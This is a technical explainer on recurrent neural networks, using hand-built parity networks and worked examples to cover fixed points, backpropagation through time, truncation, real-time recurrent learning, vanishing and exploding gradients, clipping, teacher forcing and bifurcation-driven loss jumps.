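# Recurrent neural networks: how they are trained and why their behaviour is hard to predict

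## What a recurrent network is and what it means to predict one

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network for data that come in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the samples of a sound recording. It reads the sequence one item at a time. After each item it computes a new vector of numbers, the hidden state, which it carries forward as its only memory of what came before. Recurrent networks became popular in the 2010s through their results in handwriting recognition, machine translation and medical diagnosis. The chapter "Recurrent Neural Networks" in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* describes how transformers, which relate the items of a sequence to one another directly, have since replaced them for many uses. Some current language models nevertheless contain recurrent layers.

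The simple recurrent network in Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990) takes one item of a sequence per step, along with the previous step's hidden values, which a set of "context units" feeds back in. An ordinary network can take the whole sequence at once through a row of input slots, but Elman explained why this works badly. The row sets a hard limit on the length of the input, and a pattern that arrives slightly later looks like a different pattern. For example, 011100000 and 000111000 contain the same run of three 1s but differ in four of their nine slots.

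### The update rule and how training sets it

Two equations describe almost any network of this kind:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = g(hₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the hidden state after that step, and yₜ is the output. The function f is the update rule. In a simple network, it multiplies the old hidden state by one table of numbers, adds a contribution from the input, and applies a fixed non-linear function to each entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The numbers in the tables are the network's weights.

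The network uses the same weights at every step. To read a thousand items, it applies the same f a thousand times, so it can take a sequence of any length, including lengths that did not appear in training. Shiu (2021), in *Lecture 12*, says that sharing parameters lets a network generalize across positions as well as lengths. His example is a sentence in which "in 2020" may come first or last. Unrolling a recurrent network means drawing its computation as a chain, with a copy of f for every step and each copy's output feeding the next. The result is an ordinary layered network whose layers all have the same weights.

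Nobody chooses the weights of a practical network by hand. Training starts from random values and a set of example sequences with the desired outputs. A loss function scores the network's errors as a single number, for instance the average squared difference between actual and desired output. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its slope, computes the slopes again, and repeats:

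new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

This procedure specifies what the network should output on the examples, but not how it should compute those outputs. Elman trained a small network to predict the next bit in a stream of 3,000 bits. Every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two before it (1 if they differ, 0 if they match), and the other bits were random. After 600 passes, the error dropped at every third position, where the bit could be predicted. However, the outputs showed that the network had not learned when the rule applied, because it predicted the exclusive-or of the last two bits at every position, including the random ones.

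Sussillo and Barak write in *Opening the Black Box* (2012) that training algorithms specify the function "without specifying how to perform it". Barak's laboratory page at the Technion, *Reverse engineering trained networks*, compares this, roughly, to understanding the laws of evolution without understanding the biology of a particular organism.

### Parity, and a machine with two states

Parity is a useful example task because it is small and the right answer is never in doubt. The network reads a string of 0s and 1s and, after each symbol, outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The string 1011 contains three 1s, so the answer at its end is "odd". Missing a single 1, however early in the string, makes the final answer wrong.

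A finite automaton solves parity completely. It is a machine with a fixed, finite set of states, one of them the starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. Each state also has an output. For parity two states are enough:

| Current state | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, asked what kinds of events an early model of a nerve net could signal by firing a chosen neuron, and then what kinds any finite automaton could signal by entering a chosen state. A finite automaton resembles a recurrent network because its table is also a rule for updating a state. Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because a network's hidden state can take any value in a continuous range, whereas an automaton's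 state can take only a finite number of values.

### A parity network built by hand

One hidden number is enough to do parity with ReLUs. Write h for the old hidden state, x for the input symbol and h' for the new hidden state, and let

h' = ReLU(wh + x) − 2·ReLU(wh + x − 1)

The network starts at h = 0, and anyone using it reads "odd" whenever h is above 0.5. There is a single adjustable weight, w. Set it to 1 and run the string 1011:

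- Input 1: wh + x = 0 + 1 = 1, so h' = 1 − 0 = 1. Odd.
- Input 0: wh + x = 1 + 0 = 1, so h' = 1 − 0 = 1. Still odd.
- Input 1: wh + x = 1 + 1 = 2, so h' = 2 − 2 = 0. Even.
- Input 1: wh + x = 0 + 1 = 1, so h' = 1. Odd, which is correct.

The hidden state is always 0 or 1, and for each of the four combinations of state and input symbol, the network's next state matches the one in the automaton's table. Checking these four cases is enough to prove that the network is correct on strings of any length.

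Now set w = 0.9. For hidden states between 0 and 1 the formula simplifies: an input of 0 gives h' = 0.9h, and an input of 1 gives h' = 1 − 0.9h. A stored 1 no longer stays put. It loses a tenth of its value with every 0 that follows, as happens on the string 10000000:

| Symbol read | Correct answer | h at w = 1 | h at w = 0.9 | Reading at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | odd | 1 | 1 | odd |
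| 0 | odd | 1 | 0.9 | odd |
| 0 | odd | 1 | 0.81 | odd |
| 0 | odd | 1 | 0.729 | odd |
| 0 | odd | 1 | 0.656 | odd |
| 0 | odd | 1 | 0.590 | odd |
| 0 | odd | 1 | 0.531 | odd |
| 0 | odd | 1 | 0.478 | **even** |

If the eighth symbol is a 0, h falls to 0.9⁷ = 0.478, below the threshold, so the network wrongly outputs "even" for 10000000. If the eighth symbol is a 1 instead, h becomes 1 − 0.9 × 0.531 = 0.522, and the network outputs "odd" for 10000001, which has two 1s. These are the only failures among the 256 strings of length 8, and there are none among the 254 shorter ones.

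This can be proved without running all those strings. Let e be the distance between h and the value it ought to have, 0 for even and 1 for odd. The reading is wrong exactly when e exceeds 0.5. In all four cases, e shrinks to 0.9e at each step and then grows by 0.1 if the count *before* that step was odd. The first symbol adds nothing because the count before it is 0, which is even. After n symbols e is therefore at most 1 − 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which is 0.469 at length 7 and 0.522 at length 8. To reach 0.522, the count must be odd before every symbol from the second to the eighth, so the string must begin with a 1 and six 0s, and only the last symbol is free. A single even count there keeps e at 0.469 or less.

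The same rule covers longer strings. At length 9 the network fails on 10 of the 512 strings. On strings of all 1s it makes no mistake until length 30, so a tester who tried only those would overestimate the network. Although it makes no mistakes up to length 7, its error rate on long random strings approaches one half, which is no better than guessing. This is because each running count in a random string is equally likely to be odd or even, and e is a weighted average of those parities, which in the limit falls above 0.5 as often as below.

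### Fixed points

A fixed point is a hidden state that the update rule maps to itself while the input stays constant: h\* = f(h\*, x). With the input held at 0 and w = 1, the rule is h' = h for every value from 0 to 1, so all of those values are fixed points and the network can hold any of them forever. At w = 0.9 the rule is h' = 0.9h, so 0 is the only fixed point and every other value drifts toward it. The long-run behaviour changes completely as soon as w drops below 1. At w = 0.99 the first string the network gets wrong has 70 symbols, and at w = 0.999 it has 694.

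Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, studied the same fragility in models of how a brain remembers a continuous quantity, such as the direction an animal is facing. One of their examples is a continuous-time, two-unit ReLU network with a line segment of fixed points that attracts nearby states. Small changes to its weights destroy the segment, leaving either one stable fixed point or two stable points with an unstable one between them. A curve close to the old segment remains, and the state moves slowly along it, more slowly the smaller the change in the weights. They prove that this holds generally for small changes, provided that the original set of fixed points was bounded and attracted nearby states strongly enough.

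They conclude that if an animal needs to remember a direction for tens of seconds, a memory that takes a thousand seconds to drift is as good as a perfect one. This is less reassuring for parity, because the string has no maximum length and can be long enough for the drift to matter. Two networks can give the same answers for as long as anyone observes them and still be doing different things.

The fragility belongs to this particular design, though. Sussillo and Barak sort fixed points into stable ones, to which nearby states return, and unstable ones, from which nearby states move away. The values between 0 and 1 at w = 1 are neither: nudge h from 1 to 0.98 and it stays at 0.98, with nothing to push it back. A sturdier parity network needs something that pushes. Writing s for wh + x, this one has it:

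h' = 2·ReLU(s − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(s − 0.75) − 2·ReLU(s − 1.25) + 2·ReLU(s − 1.75)

The output is exactly 1 when s is between 0.75 and 1.25, and 0 when s is below 0.25 or above 1.75. With the input at 0 and w = 1, there are now three fixed points, stable ones at 0 and 1 and an unstable one at 0.5. Changing w to 0.9 moves the unstable point to 0.625, but the other two stay at 0 and 1 and remain stable. The network gives the right answer on every string for any w from 0.75 to 1.25. At w = 1 it gives the same answers as the first design on every string, so the two differ only in how the state moves when something disturbs it.

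Gradient descent on the first design shows that a network can have a small loss and still fail on longer strings. Take the string 10 as the only training example, with a desired final state of 1. The final state is w, so the loss is (w − 1)² and its slope is 2(w − 1). Starting from w = 0.9 with a step size of 0.1, the first update gives w = 0.92, and every further update closes a fifth of the remaining gap. After twenty updates the loss has fallen from 0.01 to about 0.0000013, and the shortest string that the network gets wrong has 602 symbols. More training increases that length, but in exact arithmetic w never reaches 1. This is a toy example. Real training changes many weights at once, and van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, report trained networks that generalize parity far beyond their training strings. But they also point out that the loss contains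 no penalty for failing on strings longer than those in the training set.

### Knowing the weights and knowing the behaviour

The update rule of the w = 0.9 network fits on one line, and anyone can work out its output for any given string by hand. A computer can do the same for a network with millions of weights. In this sense every recurrent network is perfectly predictable, because we can find its output for any chosen input by running it.

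But running the network shows what it does on only one input. Someone who wants to rely on it usually wants to know how it behaves on inputs that nobody has run, for example whether it is right on all strings, or at what length it first goes wrong. The number of strings doubles with each added symbol, so a tester who tried every shorter string first would have to run about 10²¹ of them to find the first error at w = 0.99. The argument about e locates that error in a few lines because it describes how the hidden state changes instead of checking each string. Prediction in this second sense needs such a description, shorter than the list of runs and provably, or at least very probably, faithful to the network.

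Having a network's weights does not make its behaviour easy to predict. Van Rossem and Saxe call them "a complete but poor representation" of what a network does, and note that one can reorder the neurons, and so rearrange the weights, without affecting the algorithm. A long record of consistent behaviour is not enough either. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, give a network of three ReLU units that reads a string of a's and predicts, after each one, whether another will follow. After each of the first 99, it predicts another a with near certainty. After the hundredth, it predicts with near certainty that the string is over. One unit counts, and the other two stay at 0 until the count reaches their thresholds, so the outputs over the first 99 steps give no hint of the change. An observer can easily find the thresholds in the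 weights of so small a network, but inspecting the weights is not enough when thousands of units interact.

Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of such ReLU networks, whether the two assign the same probabilities to all strings. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves the same when one of the pair is a probabilistic finite automaton. These theorems rule out a method that works for every network, but they still allow proofs about particular networks, such as the four checks that settled parity at w = 1. They also assume hidden states of unlimited precision, which allow a single unit to store an entire string as the digits of one number.

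Real computers store numbers with finite precision, and Marzouk and de la Higuera cite a result that ReLU networks of finite precision are equivalent to finite automata. Such networks can't do more than finite automata because a hidden state with a fixed number of bits has only finitely many possible values, so a big enough table could list what follows each one. For 100 hidden units of 32 bits each, the table would need up to 2³²⁰⁰ rows, whereas a table for parity needs only two. Whether a trained network has a table nearly that small, and how to find it, depends on what training has done to the hidden state.

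## Computing the gradient through time and keeping it usable

Gradient descent needs the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. In a recurrent network, each weight is used at every step, so a small change to it alters the first hidden state, which alters the second, and so on to the end of the sequence. Backpropagation through time adds up these effects by applying the chain rule to the unrolled network.

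### The procedure, with a worked example

Write δₜ for the slope of the loss with respect to the hidden state hₜ. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network forward over the whole sequence and store every hidden state.
2. Compute δ at the last step directly from the loss.
3. Work backwards, multiplying by one step derivative each time: δₜ₋₁ = δₜ × ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁. If the loss also scores the output at step t−1, add the slope from that score.
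4. At each step, multiply δₜ by the immediate effect of the weight on hₜ, meaning its effect with hₜ₋₁ held fixed. The sum of these products over all steps is the gradient.

Take a network with one hidden number and no non-linear function, hₜ = w·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, starting from h₀ = 0. Let w = 0.5, let the inputs be 1, 0, 0, and let the loss be ½(h₃ − 1)². The step derivative ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ is w, and the immediate effect of w on hₜ is hₜ₋₁. The forward pass fills in the hidden states from the top of the table down, and the backward pass fills in δ from the bottom up:

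| Step t | hₜ₋₁ | hₜ | δₜ | Contribution δₜ × hₜ₋₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.1875 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.375 |

The contributions add up to −0.75. Differentiating the loss directly gives the same answer, because h₃ = w² and the slope of ½(w² − 1)² is 2w(w² − 1), which is −0.75 at w = 0.5. The slope is negative, so gradient descent raises w, and the network then keeps more of the first input until step 3.

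The backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Memory is the bigger problem, because the backward pass needs the hidden state from every step. Training a network with 1,000 hidden units on a sequence of 10,000 items requires storing ten million numbers. If the network learns from an endless stream of data, there is no last step from which to start the backward pass.

### What truncation discards

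The usual way around this is truncated backpropagation through time, which stops the backward recursion after a fixed number of steps. In the example, stopping after one step keeps only the contribution from step 3, so the computed gradient is −0.375, half the true value.

Truncation can reverse the gradient's sign as well as shrink it. If the inputs are changed to 1, −0.75, 0, the hidden states become 1, −0.25 and −0.125, and δ₃ becomes −1.125. Step 3 contributes +0.28125 and step 2 contributes −0.5625, so the true gradient is −0.28125. Cutting after one step leaves +0.28125, the true gradient with its sign reversed, so gradient descent would lower w and increase the loss.

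A training program usually cuts a long sequence into windows and passes the hidden state forward from one window to the next, but never passes δ back across the boundary. The network can use information from before the window if its weights happen to preserve it, but the gradient does not push the weights towards preserving it. *Convergence Analysis of Real-time Recurrent Learning (RTRL)* (2025) notes that the amount of computation required keeps the window much shorter than a long data sequence.

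### Carrying the derivatives forward

It is also possible to avoid the backward pass. Let Sₜ be the total derivative of hₜ with respect to w, including its effects through all earlier steps. In the example it obeys a recursion that runs in the same direction as the network:

Sₜ = hₜ₋₁ + w·Sₜ₋₁

Starting from S₀ = 0, this gives S₁ = 0, S₂ = 1 and S₃ = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Multiplying S₃ by the slope of the loss, −0.75, gives the full gradient. Williams and Zipser introduced this method, called real-time recurrent learning, in 1989. It stores no history and produces a gradient at every step.

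The drawback is that S is large. A fully connected network with n hidden units has n² recurrent weights, so S holds n³ derivatives, one for each pairing of a unit with a weight. Updating each derivative takes a sum over n units, so the total is on the order of n⁴ operations per step, the figure given in *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026). For 100 units, that is about a hundred million multiplications, compared with ten thousand for the recurrent part of the forward step.

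The amount of computation falls sharply if each unit feeds back only into itself, because most of the derivatives are then zero. But *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) points out that this saving holds only for a single recurrent layer. In a stack of layers, the input to an upper layer depends on the weights and past states of the layers below, and computing exact derivatives would require tracking those dependencies. Practitioners instead treat the lower layer's output as a fixed input, which makes the gradient approximate.

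Any version that updates the weights as it goes makes another approximation, because the stored S was computed with the old weights and is slightly out of date after each update. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the stored derivatives stale for this reason, but adds that the method is known to converge if the learning rate is small.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

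Even an exact gradient can be nearly useless for learning from distant events. The effect of an early hidden state hₖ on a later one hₜ is a product with one factor for every step between them:

∂hₜ/∂hₖ = (∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁) × (∂hₜ₋₁/∂hₜ₋₂) × … × (∂hₖ₊₁/∂hₖ)

In the one-number linear network, every factor is w, so the product is w to the power t − k. Over 100 steps, the product is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ for w = 0.9 and about 1.4 × 10⁴ for w = 1.1. Raising the weight by 0.2 therefore makes the training signal about 500 million times stronger.

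The gradient is a sum of contributions from each time step. When the backpropagated signal vanishes, the contributions from distant steps shrink but those from recent steps keep their normal size, so the gradient as a whole may not be small. The weights keep changing, but almost entirely in response to recent inputs. When the signal explodes, the contributions from distant steps dominate the sum.

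With many hidden units, each factor is a matrix containing the derivative of every new hidden value with respect to every old one. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) give conditions for vanishing and exploding gradients in this case. Their conditions depend on γ, the steepest slope of the network's non-linear function, which is 1 for tanh (an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1) and ¼ for the sigmoid (the same shape, from 0 to 1). If the recurrent weight matrix stretches every vector by a factor of less than 1/γ, the gradient shrinks at each step back through time, and the contributions from distant steps vanish. The gradient can therefore explode only if the matrix stretches some vector by more than 1/γ, though such a stretch does not guarantee that it will.

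The paper states the condition in terms of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, but the proof bounds the matrix's norm, the most it can stretch any vector, and the two can differ a lot. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with both rows equal to (2, −2) has only zero eigenvalues. If a ReLU network uses this matrix and a strongly negative bias holds the second unit at 0, the first unit doubles any disturbance at every step while it stays active. So small eigenvalues alone do not rule out an exploding gradient in a non-linear network.

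### Why a securely stored bit is hard to learn

*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) showed that keeping every step derivative close to 1 conflicts with another property we want from a memory, resistance to noise. The paper required a system to store information for any length of time, resist noise, and learn in reasonable time. Noise here includes real inputs that are irrelevant to the stored information.

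In their argument, the network stores a bit by keeping its hidden state in one of two regions. Irrelevant inputs disturb the state, so for the bit to survive, the update rule must pull disturbed states back together. If nearby states moved apart instead, a small uncertainty would grow until the state could end up in the wrong region. This pull shrinks a small disturbance at each step. The step derivatives measure that shrinkage, and the gradient is a product of them, so it shrinks too. They prove that if the inputs leave the state securely held near a stable attractor (a fixed point or cycle that draws in nearby states), the derivative of the current state with respect to the starting state tends to 0.

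The two hand-built parity networks are extreme cases of this trade-off. The sturdier one erases small errors in one step, but its step derivative at the stored values is 0, so no training signal passes back through it. The simpler one at w = 1 never corrects a disturbance, but its step derivatives are 1 and −1 for hidden states between 0 and 1, so the signal keeps its full strength over any number of steps.

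Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a single neuron, hₜ = tanh(w·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ). For w above 1 and no input, it has two stable fixed points of opposite sign, so the sign of h can store one bit. Solving for these points shows how security and trainability trade off as w grows:

| w | Stable states | Inputs below this size never flip the sign | Step derivative at a stable state | Product over 20 steps |
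|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | ±0.710 | 0.078 | 0.62 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.5 | ±0.859 | 0.208 | 0.39 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | ±0.958 | 0.533 | 0.17 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the experiment, the neuron had to end a sequence near +0.8 or −0.8, depending on the sequence's class. Training could adjust the first three inputs for each class, which stood in for the output of an earlier part of a larger network. All later inputs were random noise. With 20-step sequences and 18 runs for each combination of noise level and starting weight, training rarely succeeded when the noise was large or the starting weight small. In a further test, with the noise variance fixed at 0.2 and the starting weight at 1.25, success became very rare as the sequences grew longer.

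That last result probably has more than one cause. Noise with a variance of 0.2 has a typical size of about 0.45, far above the 0.078 that a weight of 1.25 can safely withstand. Some of those runs may have failed because the noise erased the bit rather than because the gradient had faded, so the theorem is better evidence for the trade-off than this experiment is.

According to the paper, training one part of a network to detect an event and another to remember it does not avoid the problem either, because the detector is hard to train whether or not the memory works. Until the memory works, the detector's output has almost no influence on the final error. Once it works, small changes in that output still have almost no influence, because the memory suppresses them.

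Bengio and colleagues then compared standard backpropagation with five alternatives on three tasks, including parity. Only two methods solved parity: simulated annealing, which makes random moves and accepts some that raise the loss, and a method that sent discrete error signals through hard-threshold units. Simulated annealing needed about ten times as much training as the others. The researchers wrote that gradient descent becomes less efficient as the gap grows, but they did not conclude that recurrent networks cannot learn such tasks. They wrote that if training starts with short sequences, the network quickly settles in the right region for storing a bit or computing parity. They left open whether the result holds for chaotic attractors.

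The same trade-off applies to retraining. According to *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023), the argument extends to any number of stable fixed points, and a network that already relies on them would benefit from a learning method that uses more than the gradient, such as one that injects noise.

### Clipping and orthogonal starting weights

Exploding gradients can make a single update far too large, though the problem has a simple fix. In the linear network with no inputs, a starting state of 1, and a target of 0.7 after 50 steps, the final state is w⁵⁰ and the best weight is about 0.993. At w = 1.1, the final state is 117, and the slope of the loss, ½(w⁵⁰ − 0.7)², is about 620,000. Even a step size of 0.001 would move w from 1.1 to about −620. Pascanu and colleagues describe such places as walls in the loss surface, with a smoother region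 beside them that an ordinary update jumps over.

Gradient clipping limits the length of the gradient vector. If the length exceeds a chosen threshold, the training program multiplies the whole vector by threshold ÷ length, which preserves its direction. With a threshold of 1, the update in the example moves w from 1.1 to 1.099, and about a hundred such updates bring it close to the best value. Pascanu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold based on the average gradient length over many updates, and they found that training was not very sensitive to the choice.

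Clipping shrinks the whole gradient but leaves the relative sizes of its parts unchanged. If an exploding part has size 10,000 and a useful part pointing elsewhere has size 1, clipping to length 1 shrinks the useful part to about 0.0001. Clipping also can't restore a signal that has vanished. "On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks" describes a test in which the network saw an A or a B near the start of a long sequence and another near the middle, and had to report both in order at the end. Neither plain gradient descent nor gradient descent with clipping could solve the task on sequences longer than 20 steps.

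"On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks" adds a penalty to the loss to counter vanishing gradients. For each step, the penalty compares the length of the backward signal before and after it passes through the step derivative, and it grows as their ratio departs from 1. With both clipping and the penalty, training succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps, and the networks also worked on sequences up to twice as long as those in training. The penalty needs clipping because it makes exploding gradients more likely, by keeping the state away from the attractors where gradients fade and closer to the boundaries between them. The penalty helped less on natural data. On the Nottingham collection of folk tunes, clipping reduced the test loss from 3.80 to 3.48, and adding the penalty reduced it only to 3.46.

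Another approach is to choose starting weights that preserve the signal's length. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so in a linear network with orthogonal recurrent weights the backward signal keeps its length over any number of steps. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) gives the more general aim that many of the directions in the hidden state should neither stretch nor shrink much over a long run. It measures this with Lyapunov exponents, the average growth rates per step on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 0.9 per step corresponds to an exponent of −0.105, a factor of 1.1 to +0.095, and a factor of 1 to zero.

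Orthogonal initialisation sets only the starting weights, and training can make them non-orthogonal unless the designer restricts them to orthogonal matrices throughout. A tanh also shrinks the training signal wherever its slope is below 1, and an average slope of 0.95 reduces the signal to 0.6% over 100 steps. The 1994 trade-off remains, since a matrix that preserves the training signal also preserves noise. Gates, which the next section covers, change how the network updates its hidden state so that it can learn when to preserve a value.

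### Teacher forcing

A network that generates a sequence, such as text, normally reads its own last output as its next input. During training, it commonly reads the correct previous item instead, a practice called teacher forcing. This keeps a bad guess early in the sequence from ruining all the later inputs. Pascanu and colleagues note that teacher forcing can also make exploding gradients less likely, though it requires a target at every step.

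The drawback of teacher forcing is that the network's own errors are never fed back to it during training. Suppose the correct sequence is 1, 1, 1, … and the network has learned to multiply its input by 1.02. During training, each prediction is 1.02, which is off by only 2%, so the loss is small. When the network runs on its own outputs, the error compounds, and the hundredth output is 1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.2.

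### Pretraining without running the recurrence

*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) proposes Supervised Memory Training, which applies the idea of teacher forcing to the hidden state. It trains a network on single steps, using hidden states that another model supplies, so no gradient has to travel back through a long chain of steps.

A transformer, the "encoder", supplies the vectors that the recurrent network learns to produce. It processes all the past inputs at once and compresses them into a vector of fixed size. Another transformer, the "decoder", is trained to predict future outputs from that vector and the later inputs, which forces the vector to contain whatever information about the past those outputs depend on. The recurrent network receives the encoder's vector for one step and the next input, and is trained to produce the encoder's vector for the following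 step. All three networks are trained together, and an extra term in the loss stops the encoder from giving every history the same vector.

Any input is then a constant number of operations from the output that depends on it, however far apart they are in the sequence. The number of operations that must run one after another doesn't grow with sequence length either, but total computation grows with the square of the length of history that the encoder sees.

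When the trained network runs by itself, it reads its own hidden states instead of the encoder's, so small errors accumulate, as they do with teacher forcing. A shorter second phase, which has to run step by step, corrects this by training the network on its own states to stay close to the encoder's. In experiments, the error on single steps only partly predicted the error over a long run, so a low training loss in the first phase is weak evidence that the network will work by itself.

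The two phases together beat backpropagation through time in every setting of five artificial tasks, which included copying strings and tracking the contents of a stack. Recalling pairs of associated items remained hard for both methods. The new method needed about as much data as backpropagation through time on a collection of simple children's stories, but much less on images read one pixel at a time, where useful information may lie hundreds of steps back.

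In one version, the decoder had to predict only one step ahead, so nothing connected early inputs directly to the final answer. Surprisingly, the network still learned to carry a piece of information across the whole sequence. The paper's explanation is that each training update makes the encoder's vector at one step easier to predict from the vector before it. The requirement to hold information that a late vector depends on therefore moves back one step per update, so learning to bridge a gap of T steps takes at least T updates.

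The experiments so far are modest, and no run in the main comparison took longer than a day on one graphics processor. The method could not train ordinary stacks of gated layers, whose hidden state has a layered structure that the encoder does not reproduce. A transformer cannot compute everything that a recurrent network can, so a recurrent network that only imitates a transformer may inherit its limits. The paper suggests that some backpropagation through time may be needed afterwards to overcome them.

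### Bifurcations and jumps in the loss

Gradient problems can also come from abrupt changes in the network's long-run behaviour, rather than from multiplying many factors. In a bifurcation, a small change in a weight creates or destroys a fixed point or a cycle (a set of states that the network visits repeatedly in the same order), or changes whether it is stable.

The single tanh neuron can lose a stable state when one parameter changes slightly. With w fixed at 1.5 and a constant b in place of the input, its update is hₜ = tanh(1.5·hₜ₋₁ + b). At b = 0 the stable states are ±0.859. As b falls, the upper one moves down, reaching about 0.60 at b = −0.207. At b = −0.208 it no longer exists, and a neuron that starts at 0.859 stays near 0.58 for roughly two hundred steps before settling at −0.92. On long sequences, this change of 0.001 in b therefore moves the final state by about 1.5.

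Doya suggested in the early 1990s that such bifurcations make gradients explode. Pascanu and colleagues replied that crossing a bifurcation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If the neuron above had started at −0.859, the disappearance of the upper state would not have affected it. And with b = 0, starting points of 0.001 and −0.001 lead to opposite stable states even though no bifurcation occurs. Explosion depends on whether the state crosses a boundary between regions that lead to different attractors. Later experiments gave conflicting results on how often bifurcations matter in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues found no link between bifurcations and jumps in performance, while Rehmer and Kroll found large gradients at bifurcations.

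Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, proved a link for one class of networks. These are piecewise-linear networks with the update rule

hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + W·ReLU(hₜ₋₁) + C·xₜ + b

where A is diagonal, so that it multiplies each hidden value separately. The theorems apply to any number of hidden units, and to a network whose state is on its way to a stable fixed point or cycle. They connect three types of bifurcation to the gradient:

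| Bifurcation | What happens to the fixed point or cycle | Loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate transcritical | It runs off to infinity as an eigenvalue of its step derivative approaches 1 | Tends to infinity |
| Border collision | It reaches a point where some ReLU switches on or off, and then changes its behaviour or disappears | Tends to 0 |
| Degenerate flip | An eigenvalue reaches −1 and infinitely many two-step cycles appear nearby | Tends to 0 |

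A network with one hidden unit shows why the gradient blows up in the transcritical case. Let hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + 1, which has its fixed point at 1/(1 − a). The derivative of that fixed point with respect to a is 1/(1 − a)², which is 100 at a = 0.9, 10,000 at a = 0.99 and a million at a = 0.999. The gradient stays finite on a sequence of fixed length, so the theorem's infinite gradient applies to a network that has had time to settle.

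The network hₜ = 0.5·hₜ₋₁ − 2·ReLU(hₜ₋₁) + b has a border collision at b = 0. When b is negative, there is a stable fixed point at 2b. When b is positive, the fixed point is unstable and the network alternates between two values. As b rises to 0, the slope of the fixed point with respect to the weight 0.5 fades to 0, because that weight multiplies a value that is approaching 0, but the slope with respect to b stays at 2. Eisenmann and colleagues state the theorem for the loss gradient as a whole, but this example suggests a narrower reading, in which the gradient fades only for the weights that multiply the vanishing value.

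The search program SCYFI helps find bifurcations in larger networks by locating their cycles. It starts with a guess at which ReLUs are on at each step of a cycle, which reduces the search to a linear equation, and solves that equation. If the solution has the same on-off pattern as the guess, the cycle is real. Otherwise, the program uses the solution's pattern as its next guess. In one test, a network with 272 parameters was trained to reproduce the voltage of a rodent brain cell. The loss fell over most of training but jumped several times, and SCYFI traced one jump to a degenerate transcritical bifurcation. Just before the bifurcation, the network reproduced the cell's voltage well. At the bifurcation, its hidden values diverged towards minus infinity.

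The theorems do not cover tanh or gated networks, and they do not cover several other kinds of bifurcation. A jump in the loss of a tanh or gated network may well have the same cause, but no one has yet proved this.

### Training on chaotic data

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially until they are effectively unrelated. The largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures the average rate of this separation, is positive. A network that reproduces such a system must also be chaotic, so its product of step derivatives grows exponentially. An exponent of 0.1 per step multiplies a small disturbance by about 22,000 over 100 steps.

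*On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that for all major types of recurrent network, gradients always explode if the network's behaviour is chaotic, and stay bounded if it settles into a fixed point or cycle. This is compatible with the result on bifurcations, since bounded gradients can still be very large. When the data are chaotic, a network that learns the task correctly will have exploding gradients, so weights that prevent the explosion also prevent the network from fitting the data.

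The method in the 2021 paper interrupts the growth by replacing the network's hidden state with one inferred from the data, at intervals that depend on the largest Lyapunov exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, a disturbance doubles about every seven steps, so a reset every seven steps keeps the growth to roughly a factor of two.

*Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) mixes the two states at each step, using a fraction α of the state inferred from the data and 1 − α of the network's own. This multiplies each step derivative by 1 − α. If no step can stretch a disturbance by more than a factor r, any α above 1 − 1/r brings the stretch below 1. For r = 1.25, that means α above 0.2. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that, with r set to the sum of the norms of A and W, an α in this range rules out the degenerate transcritical bifurcation in their piecewise-linear networks.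 In their example, the loss curve had several sharp jumps without mixing, even with clipping, but was smooth with α = 0.1. However, an α large enough to prevent every explosion also makes distant signals fade, which weakens long-range learning.

### What to measure during training

The loss alone rarely tells these faults apart, but a few cheap measurements do:

| Fault | Measurement | Sign of the fault |
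|---|---|---|
| Error in the gradient code | Raise and lower one weight slightly and compare the change in loss with the computed slope | The two disagree |
| Window too short | Compute the gradient again with a window twice as long | Its size or direction changes a lot |
| Vanishing gradient | Plot the size of δₜ against t | It falls exponentially towards the start of the sequence |
| Exploding gradient | Record the gradient's length before clipping | Sudden peaks, or clipping at nearly every update |
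| Teacher-forcing mismatch | Compare the error on correct inputs with the error when the network reads its own outputs | The second error grows with length |
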